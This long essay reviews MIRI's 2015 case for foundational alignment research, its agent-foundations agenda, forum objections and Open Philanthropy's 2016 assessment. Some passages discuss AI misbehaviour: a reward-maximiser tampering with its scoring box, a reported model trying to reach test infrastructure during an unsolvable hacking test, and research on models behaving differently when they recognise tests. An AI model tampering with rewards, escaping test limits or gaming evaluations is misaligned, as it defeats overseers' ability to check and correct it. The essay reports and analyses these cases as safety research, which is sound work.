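# Nate Soares's "What Sets MIRI Apart?" and MIRI's 2015 case for foundational research

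## The 2015 post: why fund MIRI and not leave it to Google

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2015 its staff did mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially smarter-than-human ones, pursue what people intend. On August 14, four weeks into a fundraiser, executive director Nate Soares published *What Sets MIRI Apart?* (2015), a blog post for people who already worried about advanced AI and wanted to know why they should give to MIRI in particular.

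Questions from two readers had prompted the post. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, wrote that he considered AI a real concern but could not tell whether MIRI had the right people or approach. He asked, "if you agree AI matters, why MIRI?" Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, asked what he could expect the team to accomplish, and then asked what he called the much bigger question, "what would MIRI do that Google wouldn't?" Google had money, excellent programmers, several newly bought AI companies and an AI ethics board. It seemed to Tager that Google was working on the same problem directly, while MIRI only theorised about it.

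Soares quoted only parts of the two letters. Rob Bensinger, MIRI's outreach coordinator, had quoted them more fully four days earlier in *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015). In these versions, Fritz said that people like him, who could not assess the research themselves, needed "a lot of corroboration from unaffiliated, impressive sources". Tager warned that academics would distrust MIRI's habit of publishing its own papers without peer review. Bensinger addressed the concerns about publications and reputation, and left the question about Google for Soares to answer.

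### MIRI and its field in the summer of 2015

According to MIRI's news posts from that summer, including *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), Soares attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, took a research post at the institute soon afterwards, and became executive director only on June 1, 2015.

Soares's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes how quickly the field had changed. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new nonprofit, brought leading AI academics, company researchers and the few organisations that studied long-term AI risk to a conference in Puerto Rico. The conference produced an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, with a list of research priorities that cited MIRI's work extensively.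 Elon Musk then gave $10 million for grants. MIRI won $250,000 of this for its own research, spread over three years, and another $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project.

So Soares was asking for money just after the field had received some, which made Tager's question harder to dismiss than it would have been a year earlier.

### The three reasons

Soares's short answer was that MIRI had a brilliant team doing "fundamental theoretical research that almost nobody else is pursuing". He wrote that most academics did not work on alignment and that none did so full-time. Most people in industry did not work on it either, which he knew from talking with a number of them. The rest of the post mainly explains why both groups stayed away from it.

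Soares first discussed time horizons. AI researchers had promised too much in earlier decades and suffered for it, and they had learned that work goes better with goals a few years off. This strategy succeeded, but it also left long-term questions somewhat stigmatized, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the broad range of human cognitive abilities, became nearly a taboo subject. Soares thought the mood was starting to shift. Bensinger gave direct evidence of the taboo. More than once, reviewers had rejected MIRI papers because they found the results interesting but the AI motivation too strange, and MIRI had begun sending out versions with the motivation stripped down.

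Soares next divided computer science problems into two classes. Class 1 problems are those we could solve in principle, with unlimited computing power, but not yet in practice, while Class 2 problems are those we don't know how to solve even in principle. MIRI was trying to move alignment problems from Class 2 to Class 1. Soares argued that companies are best suited to Class 1 work and that academics mostly do it too, by taking an existing formalism such as probability theory, extending it, and looking for approximations that a computer can run. New foundations tend to appear only when somebody deliberately looks for them. He had already argued for this search in an earlier post, *MIRI's Approach*, and here he mostly relied on that argument.

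His last reason was that MIRI had no competing priorities. Academics follow curiosity and tractability, and companies follow profits over the short and medium term. MIRI's researchers did not teach, did not chase publishable side questions, and would not switch problems to win a grant or because a grant had run out. This is true but incomplete, because the researchers had other duties. Soares (2015) described them in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, a request for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their donations and careers. Besides research, three researchers had been running workshops, attending conferences, visiting companies, and recruiting. He wrote that a larger team would give each of them longer stretches of uninterrupted work.

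Soares therefore drew the fairly narrow conclusion that, at least in the near term, solutions "to the specific problems we're looking ..." were most likely to come from MIRI and its collaborators. A footnote narrows the claim further by noting that MIRI had picked those problems partly because they did not seem to be on the field's default path. If a group picks problems that others are unlikely to take up, the absence of rivals is poor evidence that the problems matter, so a donor had to believe already, on other grounds, that they did.

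### The answer about Google

Soares's short answer to Tager was that MIRI would do the fundamental theoretical research. He reported that when he described MIRI's open problems to industry researchers, some said that the questions were very important, that they were not working on them, and that he should let them know if he found answers. About as often, people said that the tool he wanted would be wonderful but sounded impossible to get, or asked why he thought anybody needed it. By the end of all these conversations, the researchers tended to agree that the tool would be useful if MIRI could develop it, and asked to hear of any results. Soares added in a footnote that the reaction he got had little correlation with the problem he described.

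The footnote deserves more attention than he gave it. All of these reactions are evidence that companies were not doing the work. They are mixed evidence that the work was worth doing, since a researcher who asks why anybody needs the tool is expressing doubt, and "let us know if you find some answers" is easy to say. There was also no problem on MIRI's list that industry people generally admired or generally dismissed. That might be because the field was very young and its members did not yet share standards for what counts as a good question. It might also be because MIRI had not yet explained well why it wanted these tools.

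Soares wrote that companies often did safety research. They tried to make deep neural networks more transparent, to lower error rates, and to improve calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. Their main effort went into making practical systems more general, through work on hierarchical planning, continual learning and transfer learning. He said that MIRI and the companies had good relations and kept track of each other's work, but that no major company was competing with MIRI.

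Soares argued against waiting for Google to do this research. He did not expect smarter-than-human AI within a decade, and he was not confident enough that any one company would keep its lead that long to rely on it alone. MIRI hoped to produce basic conceptual tools, which he compared to probability theory, that would make AGI systems safer whatever their architecture and whoever built them. He thought such tools should come from "an impartial third party that answers to the public rather than to its shareholders".

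MIRI had no shareholders, but it is less clear in what sense it answered to the public, since it depended on its donors and had its own research programme to defend. Impartiality also seems to matter less for mathematics than for, say, safety inspections, because anyone can check and use a theorem, even one proved at Google. The better argument is the one about incentives, that a company would have little reason to pay for the theorem.

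Soares closed by saying he would welcome competition. Until it arrived, he argued, donors who wanted at least one group working on the Class 2 problems should fund MIRI.

### The early start, argued elsewhere

Soares and Bensinger argued in other posts for the same fundraiser that MIRI deserves support because it started early. Soares does not make that argument in this post.

Soares made the boldest version of the argument in *Why Now Matters* (July 20, 2015), where he wrote that he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. That preference implies a discount rate of at least about 15 percent a year. One reason he gave was that large funders would probably enter the field soon. The US National Science Foundation was showing interest, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already given some money for alignment work to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley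 computer scientist who co-wrote the leading AI textbook. The other reason was that researchers had little consensus on how to approach the problem, so whoever was active in 2015 could help set the direction, and people at MIRI "have been thinking about these problems for a long time". Soares feared that the attention Musk and Bostrom had attracted would otherwise go into making drones and driverless cars safer. He thought that if MIRI waited until 2018 to grow, it might already have missed its best opportunities.

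MIRI (2015) made the same point when it announced the fundraiser, saying that it came to the new conversation with "a host of relevant open problems already in hand".

In *When AI Accelerates AI* (2015), Bensinger gave a different reason for haste. He expected AI that matched humans at science to either cause or result from a period of unusually fast progress. Such systems could help build better ones, and investment would grow as they improved. A single theoretical insight might also solve several problems in a row. If the problem of building such AI was very hard, the solution might have to wait for other technologies that sped up progress in general. If capabilities work accelerated more than safety work, researchers would have less time than it seemed, and less time between seeing what advanced AI looks like and needing the safety work finished. Interest in safety might grow too, but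 Bensinger thought a matching rise in capabilities investment might cancel that out. He granted that people who start early run a larger risk of working on the wrong thing, but judged that starting too late would be far worse.

That is an argument for somebody to start soon, but not for preferring MIRI over a new group at a university. The case for preferring MIRI depends on Soares's claim about experience, which MIRI's history only partly supports.

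According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the stated purpose of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which is the worry behind alignment research. But for much of the following decade the institute worked on other things, including the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it ran from 2006 to 2012, and a community of people interested in human rationality. It took its present name in January 2013. That April, MIRI (2013) explained that it had narrowed its work from research, rationality training and the Summit to research alone. It would put less effort into outreach and turn its research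 towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", the older name for alignment. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would continue to leave most outreach and strategy research to groups such as FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's centre at Oxford.

By July 2015 MIRI had been a technical research institute for a little over two years, and it had three researchers. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) lists them as Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, who joined in March 2014, and Patrick LaVictoire, who joined in March 2015. The long experience was mostly that of Yudkowsky, who had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. The institute's own head start in technical work was short, though two years mattered somewhat in a field this small, and the references to MIRI in the Puerto Rico research priorities suggest that it already had some influence.

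### Was almost nobody else doing it?

The case for MIRI in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* depends on a factual claim about other people's work, and Soares's evidence for it is what those people told him. He named none of them and didn't say how many there were, and he was raising money at the time. But he was well placed to know. He had visited companies and attended the Puerto Rico conference, and he remarked that the field "is large, but it isn't that large". A single academic working full-time on alignment could also have publicly refuted the claim by writing in. It is reasonable to believe him, though Fritz had asked to hear from unaffiliated people and instead got Soares's account of what they said.

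Bensinger was more specific, naming two people who had FLI grants for their own projects, Russell and the Berkeley researcher Paul Christiano. A donor could therefore fund an individual to do a particular piece of work but, he wrote, could not fund another group with a long-term programme. MIRI was the only research organisation he knew of that even claimed to specialise in early technical work on alignment. He wrote that MIRI would love to have competitors, but "they don't yet exist". FHI, FLI and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had wider interests, such as forecasting, strategy and other global risks.

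Even the individuals had ties to MIRI. Christiano had worked with its researchers on one of their recent results, and Russell had just become an official research adviser. FLI had also awarded $227,212 to Owain Evans at FHI for work on algorithms that learn human preferences, and his collaborator, Jessica Taylor, was about to join MIRI. Soares wrote that fewer than five people had worked on alignment full-time in the summer of 2014. Most of them must have been his own team, which then consisted of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and himself.

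For outside support, Bensinger quoted a 2014 article in *The Huffington Post* by Russell, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads FLI. They wrote that little serious research went on outside four small nonprofits, one of them MIRI. This is closer to what Fritz wanted, but Russell and Tegmark were both MIRI advisers by the time Bensinger quoted them, and the article predates Musk's grants. Bensinger himself advised donors who wanted detailed independent assessments of MIRI's output to "wait a bit".

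The charity evaluator GiveWell published a better check the same month, a survey of the field called *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). GiveWell also had connections to MIRI, since Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor as executive director, had left to work there. But it had looked at MIRI in 2012 and decided not to recommend it, so it was hardly beholden to the institute. The survey, which GiveWell called a shallow overview, reported that the problem received "very little attention" from dedicated researchers, few of whom had substantial expertise in machine learning. It listed the four nonprofits and a new study at Stanford, but had financial figures for only two of these five organisations: about $1 million a year for FHI and $1,237,557 in revenue for MIRI in 2014.

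GiveWell thus agreed with Soares about the size of the field, but two other parts of its survey fit his case less well. First, FLI's call for proposals had drawn more than 300 applications, asking for nearly $100 million. Some of these were presumably for work in law or economics, which the call also covered, but the number suggests that researchers lacked funding more than interest. Second, GiveWell's scientific advisers on the subject, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had listed research that might reduce the risks of advanced AI, including calibration and making a system's decisions easier for people to understand. Soares had classed calibration and transparency as ordinary industry safety work, different in type from MIRI's. If Amodei and Steinhardt were right, companies were already doing some of the research the problem required, and only the approach was unique to MIRI.

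A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong took a position between the two. Responding to Soares's *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), the commenter noted that FLI's grants were now funding several teams to work on learning human values and on safer neural networks. But the commenter thought nobody was studying the longer-term problem of what happens when a very powerful neural network has learned values that differ somewhat from ours. This supports Soares's claim that the work was neglected, but MIRI's agenda did not fill this gap either, since it was deliberately not about neural networks.

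Soares's "almost nobody" is a reasonably accurate description of August 2015. MIRI later summarised the post on its website as being about research "that nobody else is doing yet", which is harder to defend because it drops the "almost". How much the neglect should have influenced a donor depends on whether alignment needed the foundations MIRI was looking for, or whether the work on calibration and transparency was a start on the same problem.

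### What the donors decided

MIRI had replaced its usual matching fundraiser with five targets, and told donors what it would do at each.

| Target | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue current work with a year's reserves and add one to three researchers |
| $500,000 | Grow to about ten core researchers and hire one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
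| $1.5 million | Recruit top mathematicians from around the world, with more competitive offers |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, host conferences and retreats, and extend the reserves |
| $6 million | Set up separate teams to attack alignment from very different angles |

In describing the $6 million plan, Soares wrote that MIRI's current agenda was not the only way to approach the problem. The drive fell far short of $6 million. On the morning of August 31, its last day, the total was $543,373. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015) gives a final figure of $631,957 from 263 donors, an average of about $2,400 each. It was the largest fundraiser MIRI had ever run, and it passed the $500,000 target but raised less than half of the $1.5 million one.

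The team grew more slowly than MIRI had promised under the second target. Taylor started in August, the mathematician Andrew Critch in September, and Scott Garrabrant, who had just finished a doctorate at UCLA, in December. A fourth recruit, the former Google engineer Mihály Bárász, postponed his start. Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer, counted six core researchers at the end of the year and wrote that MIRI had held off on further hiring in early 2016 while the new researchers settled in.

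## The theoretical argument: problems we cannot solve even in principle

Soares's remarks about foundations in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* depend on *MIRI's Approach*, an essay MIRI published on July 27, 2015. In it he assumed that people will first build smarter-than-human AI by writing new software rather than by copying a human brain into a computer, and he left the political side of the problem to other organisations. Most of the essay explains how MIRI chose its research problems. The researchers looked for candidates by asking what they would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had unlimited computing power and wanted an AI with only a very simple goal.

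MIRI then kept the problems that passed three filters: they had to be tractable, meaning mathematicians could make progress on them right away; uncrowded, meaning ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them along the way; and critical, meaning people could not safely leave them to a machine. Soares expected AI systems to do much of the later research, but he did not want them to design methods of reliable reasoning if their own reasoning was unreliable.

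Soares thought these filters were uncontroversial. He expected more disagreement about his claim that the question leads to results that will make AI safer regardless of its architecture.

### Why Soares wanted more than testing

In 2015 engineers were improving neural networks largely by trial and error, without a good theory of why the networks worked so well. Soares accepted this for ordinary products. For a superintelligent system he considered extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient". He illustrated the danger with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits did not use the board's capacitors, which human designers consider essential. Its tracks acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

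That circuit would stop working in a room without a computer. A simulated board would probably have left out the tracks' ability to pick up radio signals, so tests on it would not have revealed that the search could produce such a design. The experiment supports the modest claim that tests can miss whatever the testers forgot to model. It doesn't show that testing on real equipment fails, since such testing revealed the radio.

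Soares also posted the essay on LessWrong under the username So8res. In the comments on *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a reader noticed that MIRI kept citing this one experiment and asked if there were others. Soares said it was the first example that came to mind and named two more papers from the 1990s.

### What brute force can do

Soares next described a problem that we could solve with unlimited computing power. A box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers, and nobody can break or alter it. A programmer who knows nothing about vision could write an algorithm that becomes very good at answering. The method is a limited version of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a reward-maximising agent, which no real computer can run.

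The algorithm treats every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match what the box has done so far. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler hypotheses count for more.

Suppose two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 2^-10 and 2^-12, a ratio of four to one, so they become 0.8 and 0.2 when we scale them to add up to 1. If the shorter program predicts a score of 0.5 for some action and the longer one predicts a score of 1, the action's expected score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The algorithm repeats this calculation for every available sequence of actions and carries out the one with the highest expected score.

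The box has to be indestructible because of that last step. If some sequence of actions would open the box and permanently fix the score at 1, and both programs predicted this correctly, tampering would have an expected score of 1, compared with 0.6 for answering the question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a similar real attempt, in which a model given a hacking test that was accidentally unsolvable ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test infrastructure.

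### Why brute force cannot make diamonds

Soares then changed the task. The programmer now has a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories and laboratories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four others. To keep the problem simple, the programmer does not care what the machine takes apart to get the carbon.

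Roughly, the machine must build a model of the world from its observations, predict how the world would change under each possible plan, and rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain.

AIXI's method fails on the diamond problem because its hypotheses are opaque. In the box problem, a hypothesis only has to output a predicted score, but in the diamond problem the machine has to find the carbon atoms inside the hypothesis. The hypothesis is just some program that reproduces the observations, and no part of its code is labelled "carbon". The machine could still calculate that the 10-bit program deserves a weight of 0.8, but it would have no quantity of diamond to multiply by that weight.

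Labelling the atoms by hand would not be enough either, because the machine will learn more physics. It may start with a model made of atoms, replace them with protons, neutrons and electrons, and later move to quantum mechanics. Its goal has to keep referring to the same things throughout. Humans manage this somehow, starting with people and rocks and adding deeper levels as they discover them, but in 2015 nobody knew how to write the procedure down.

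An obvious workaround is to give a supervisor a reward button to press whenever the machine does something useful for making diamonds. The programmers can identify the button's signal by hand, which turns the task back into the box problem, except that this box is breakable. Soares also doubted that correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system would always come down to maximising a signal controlled by a much less intelligent supervisor.

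This is the distinction between Class 1 and Class 2 problems. Image recognition was Class 1, because the box shows how to do it in principle, and so was natural language, by the same argument applied to conversations. Making diamonds was Class 2. Soares called deep learning a very powerful tool for Class 1 problems, but he thought those problems mattered more for making AI capable than for aligning it. He admitted that the division was imperfect. One difficulty is that the box must already include a way to determine which answers are right. That is easy for picture quizzes, but if the question is whether an action was good for people, building the box is a large part of the alignment problem.

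### The research agenda

MIRI had already organised the problems it found this way into a research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) described six topics.

| Topic | Main question |
|---|---|
| World-models | How should a system learn about a world that contains the system itself, and find in its model the things its goals refer to? |
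| Decision theory | How should a system work out what would happen if it took an action that, given its code, it will not take? |
| Logical uncertainty | How should a system assign probabilities to statements that follow from what it knows but take too much computation to check? |
| Reasoning about more capable successors | How can a system trust a smarter one whose choices it cannot predict? |
| Error tolerance | How can we design a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down? |
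| Value learning | How can a system learn what its operators want, and notice when its training examples leave the answer open? |

MIRI grouped the first four under highly reliable agent design, the search for complete, principled descriptions of how an AI should reason and decide. AIXI falls short of this partly because it sits outside its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to understand.

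In their example for decision theory, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Say that each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the other gets 0. Standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed, so defecting always gains a point. But the copy runs the same code and will make the same move, so both players get 2 points or both get 1, and cooperating is better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that gets this case right, as well as harder ones where the opponent is only similar or runs the same procedure in another programming language. They thought this would matter in practice because other agents will often act on predictions of what an AI will do.

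The problem of logical uncertainty arises because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone could know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will fall into. MIRI later studied this problem in its work on logical induction.

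Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, which creates a problem for the work on successors. A system might try to show that its successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that the two reason the same way and that its own reasoning is sound. In formal logic, that argument leads to contradictions.

The last two topics, error tolerance and value learning, are closer to what most people would expect of safety research. One small test problem in error tolerance was to find preferences that make an AI shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Penalties for deception did not seem promising, because the AI could look for behaviour that deceives people but falls outside the technical definition of deception. In value learning, Soares and Fallenstein worried that an AI trained on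 examples of happy people might learn to build simple animatronic figures that look happy.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in the agenda that some people regarded decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI research, and they agreed that progress there might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. But they argued that it would help alignment much more, since people might reach superintelligence without the theory but would then be unlikely to align it.

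### The historical precedents

Soares supported the approach with cases in which theory came before practice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a famous chess-playing machine was a hoax, but partly because he mistakenly believed that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. By Soares's count, it took another 46 years to get to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Deep Blue could not search the whole tree, but its designers needed the idea of such a tree. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before modern computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its formal foundations after centuries of paradoxes.

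These cases show that people can sometimes solve a problem in principle long before they can solve it in practice, and that the solution can be very useful later. They don't show how often this happens, because Soares picked successes and did not count the theories that led nowhere or the technologies that were developed without a theory. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that "in many cases, application has preceded theory", and argued only that theory ought to come first where mistakes could kill people. Soares described deep learning as a case where practice was ahead of theory.

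Chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, so Shannon did not have to work out what the problem was. In the diamond example, that is most of the work. Probability theory is a closer match, and Soares considered it a particularly good analogy. But gamblers, insurers and scientists had used probability long before Kolmogorov, so he could check his axioms against what they already knew, while MIRI had no advanced AI systems to check its ideas against.

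### Objections from LessWrong

In the highest-rated comment on the LessWrong version, Jacob Cannell argued that MIRI had inherited an obsession with exact solutions from an older kind of computer science. He thought modern machine learning was more like computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and engineers experiment to find out which approximations are worth using. He proposed testing safety by experiment too, long before superintelligence. Developers could start with 100 childlike AGIs, keep the designs that behaved best, and repeat this with larger and more intelligent populations.

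Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for exact solutions, and that even AIXI can only guess at its environment. He compared the situation to that of expert systems in the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of logical statements using many ad hoc rules. Their builders could have said that the world was too messy for anything better. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how variables depend on one another, and these made a class of ad hoc methods obsolete. Soares believed AI was still missing several equally important tools.

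Cannell replied that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the first technique to replace expert systems nearly everywhere. Later events support his account. He listed Go programs among the remaining exceptions, and within a year a program built around neural networks had beaten one of the world's best players.

Cannell's testing proposal fared worse in the discussion. In a reply that Soares endorsed, another commenter said that tests on a weak system are useful only if we can state safety properties that will still hold when the system has more resources. Manfred, another commenter, added that an AI that depends on people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. More trials add little because the AI has the same reason in each one. Cannell thought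 developers could avoid this problem by testing AIs in simulated worlds without letting them learn that they had creators.

Kaj Sotala made what seems to me the sharper objection, so to speak, from inside the theory.

Soares had told Cannell that extra computing power cannot make a problem harder, because a programmer can always leave it unused. Sotala agreed, but he thought that assuming unlimited power could lead researchers to look for solutions in the wrong place. An AIXI-like system can use a single true model of the world, so its problem arises when that model turns out to contain no carbon atoms. A real system has to switch between rough and detailed models to save computing time. Its designers would have to ensure that "carbon" refers to matching things in each model, which is a different question from MIRI's. Sotala expected that anyone building AGI would have to answer this question,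 and he thought experimental machine learning was the best way to do so.

If Sotala was right, the diamond problem fails MIRI's test for uncrowded problems. Jacob Steinhardt replied "+1" to Sotala's comment, and Soares did not respond to the point in the thread.

MIRI could also have chosen a different simplification. Soares mentioned in a footnote that one could instead assume reliable predictions of human behaviour and ask what would still be missing. He credited that approach to Christiano in the LessWrong comments on MIRI's fundraiser. This approach is less vulnerable to Sotala's objection because it starts from an ability that machine learning might supply.

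### Neural networks and the argument in 2026

In his exchange with Cannell, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, and perhaps to demonstrate the system discovering general relativity. He asked whether Cannell expected the programmer to say instead that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell did expect neural networks, but he thought the programmer would know in fair detail what their circuits were doing.

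Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory the agenda cites, wrote in the fundraiser thread that it looked like "pretty clear sailing" for neural networks to become the first form of AGI. Dai, the commenter who had noticed a gap in the work that FLI's grants were funding, also wanted a team to study how to teach such a system to do philosophy. Soares had heard similar predictions elsewhere. *What Sets MIRI Apart?* describes critics asking in 2014 how MIRI's research could matter when nobody knew the architecture of future AI, and in 2015 how it could matter when Google was obviously going to use neural networks. Soares gave both objections the same answer, that the tools should help with many architectures.

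Wei Dai's forecast has held up well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large trained networks, and their developers only partly understand how they work. Soares expected a proper explanation, but the alternative he offered is now much closer to the truth than either that explanation or Cannell's answer.

This makes the premise about testing more important, and recent evidence supports it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents behave in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved the results substantially if the description was correct and worsened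 them substantially if it was wrong.

The models behaved better in real use than in tests, which is reassuring. But if a model's test score depends on what it guesses the test is for, the score is an uncertain guide to what the model will do elsewhere. Current models often recognise when they are being tested and speculate about what the tests measure, which also counts against Cannell's plan to keep AIs ignorant of their situation.

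The proposed remedy, the agenda's mathematics, has done less well. Hsu and Arnesen found the gap without using it, through experiments that compared tests with real use and changed what the models were told. Soares and Fallenstein had explained in advance why the theory might not be enough. They wanted to understand both what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that particular system solves it, and they said the second part would have to wait until practical systems existed. Much of the difficulty with trained networks lies in the second part, and a better theory of ideal decisions does not show what a network has learned.

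The way AI developed therefore gives little support to MIRI's claim that its tools would help whatever architecture AI used. The agenda's more pessimistic prediction remains unresolved. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that people might build superintelligence using methods they did not understand, but doubted that anyone could align a system built that way.

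## What outside reviewers made of the research

In 2015 Bensinger advised donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment of MIRI to wait a bit. They got one in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and was deciding how much to give MIRI. Open Philanthropy explained its decision at length because its staff, like other donors, found MIRI's work hard to judge.

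### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty. The other, by Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar, dealt with formal systems that reason about their own proofs. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Christiano might have helped write, since he was now one of its technical advisers.

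Christiano and three other advisers (Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) split up four of the papers so that two advisers reviewed each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. The remaining result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to discuss their findings.

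The selection left out the paper that MIRI thought most likely to impress outsiders. That paper was on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns agents that must predict others as complex as themselves. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares published the predictions he had made before the reviews. He gave the paper at least a 40 percent chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, compared with 8 to 25 percent for the four papers that they did review.

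### What the reviewers found

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It called the second conclusion especially tentative. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After discussion with the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

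Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. It considers a program that will install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Gödel's theorem prevents the program from trusting its own proof system, so Fallenstein and Kumar gave each version slightly stronger assumptions than its successor. These assumptions say that inaccessible cardinals, which are extremely large sets, exist. A program that assumes three of them can trust proofs that need only two, and its successor can trust proofs that need only one. The outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

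The reviews of the other two published papers were much harsher. One, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about learning from computations whose answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that it would take an expert a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof, because the published one had gaps. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He then agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

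The second reviewer also found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when studying a problem that exists because computing power is limited. An outside reviewer of the other paper, *Inductive Coherence*, complained that algorithms of its kind work through every possible proof and so take exponential time. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He considered even an impractically slow algorithm progress, because the existing models of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all.

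An adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* raised an objection that is harder to answer. The paper guarantees that a system's probabilities will eventually respect certain logical patterns. A system could meet that standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser cared more about how a system behaves when it has to act, and suggested double Q-learning as a better model for research. Double Q-learning corrects a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how good its situation is. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

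### What the low marks mean

Soares and Yudkowsky had both warned that reviewers would probably give the research low marks. Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques people eventually use in safe AI will probably have very simple cores, and that reviewers who have not struggled with the problem will think "Oh I could have thought of that". MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

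The prediction was largely correct, but that gives MIRI's case little support. A group that did weak research and knew outsiders disliked it could have made the same forecast. Soares also gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10 percent chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, so MIRI did not fully understand what outsiders would value. But Yudkowsky's point does weaken one of the measures. If the hard part is finding the right question, the time a student needs to prove the theorem afterwards is a poor measure of the achievement.

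The advisers judged the work's relevance separately from the difficulty of its proofs. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, AI is still advancing through deep learning. In his reply to the reviews, Soares said he disagreed with the advisers on two points. He thought that aligning AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than they expected, and that using basic research to change which kind of advanced AI came first would be easier. His belief about basic research now looks wrong, but it is still unclear whether he was right about alignment.

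### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, because of its doubts about the research. It gave $500,000 for one year instead.

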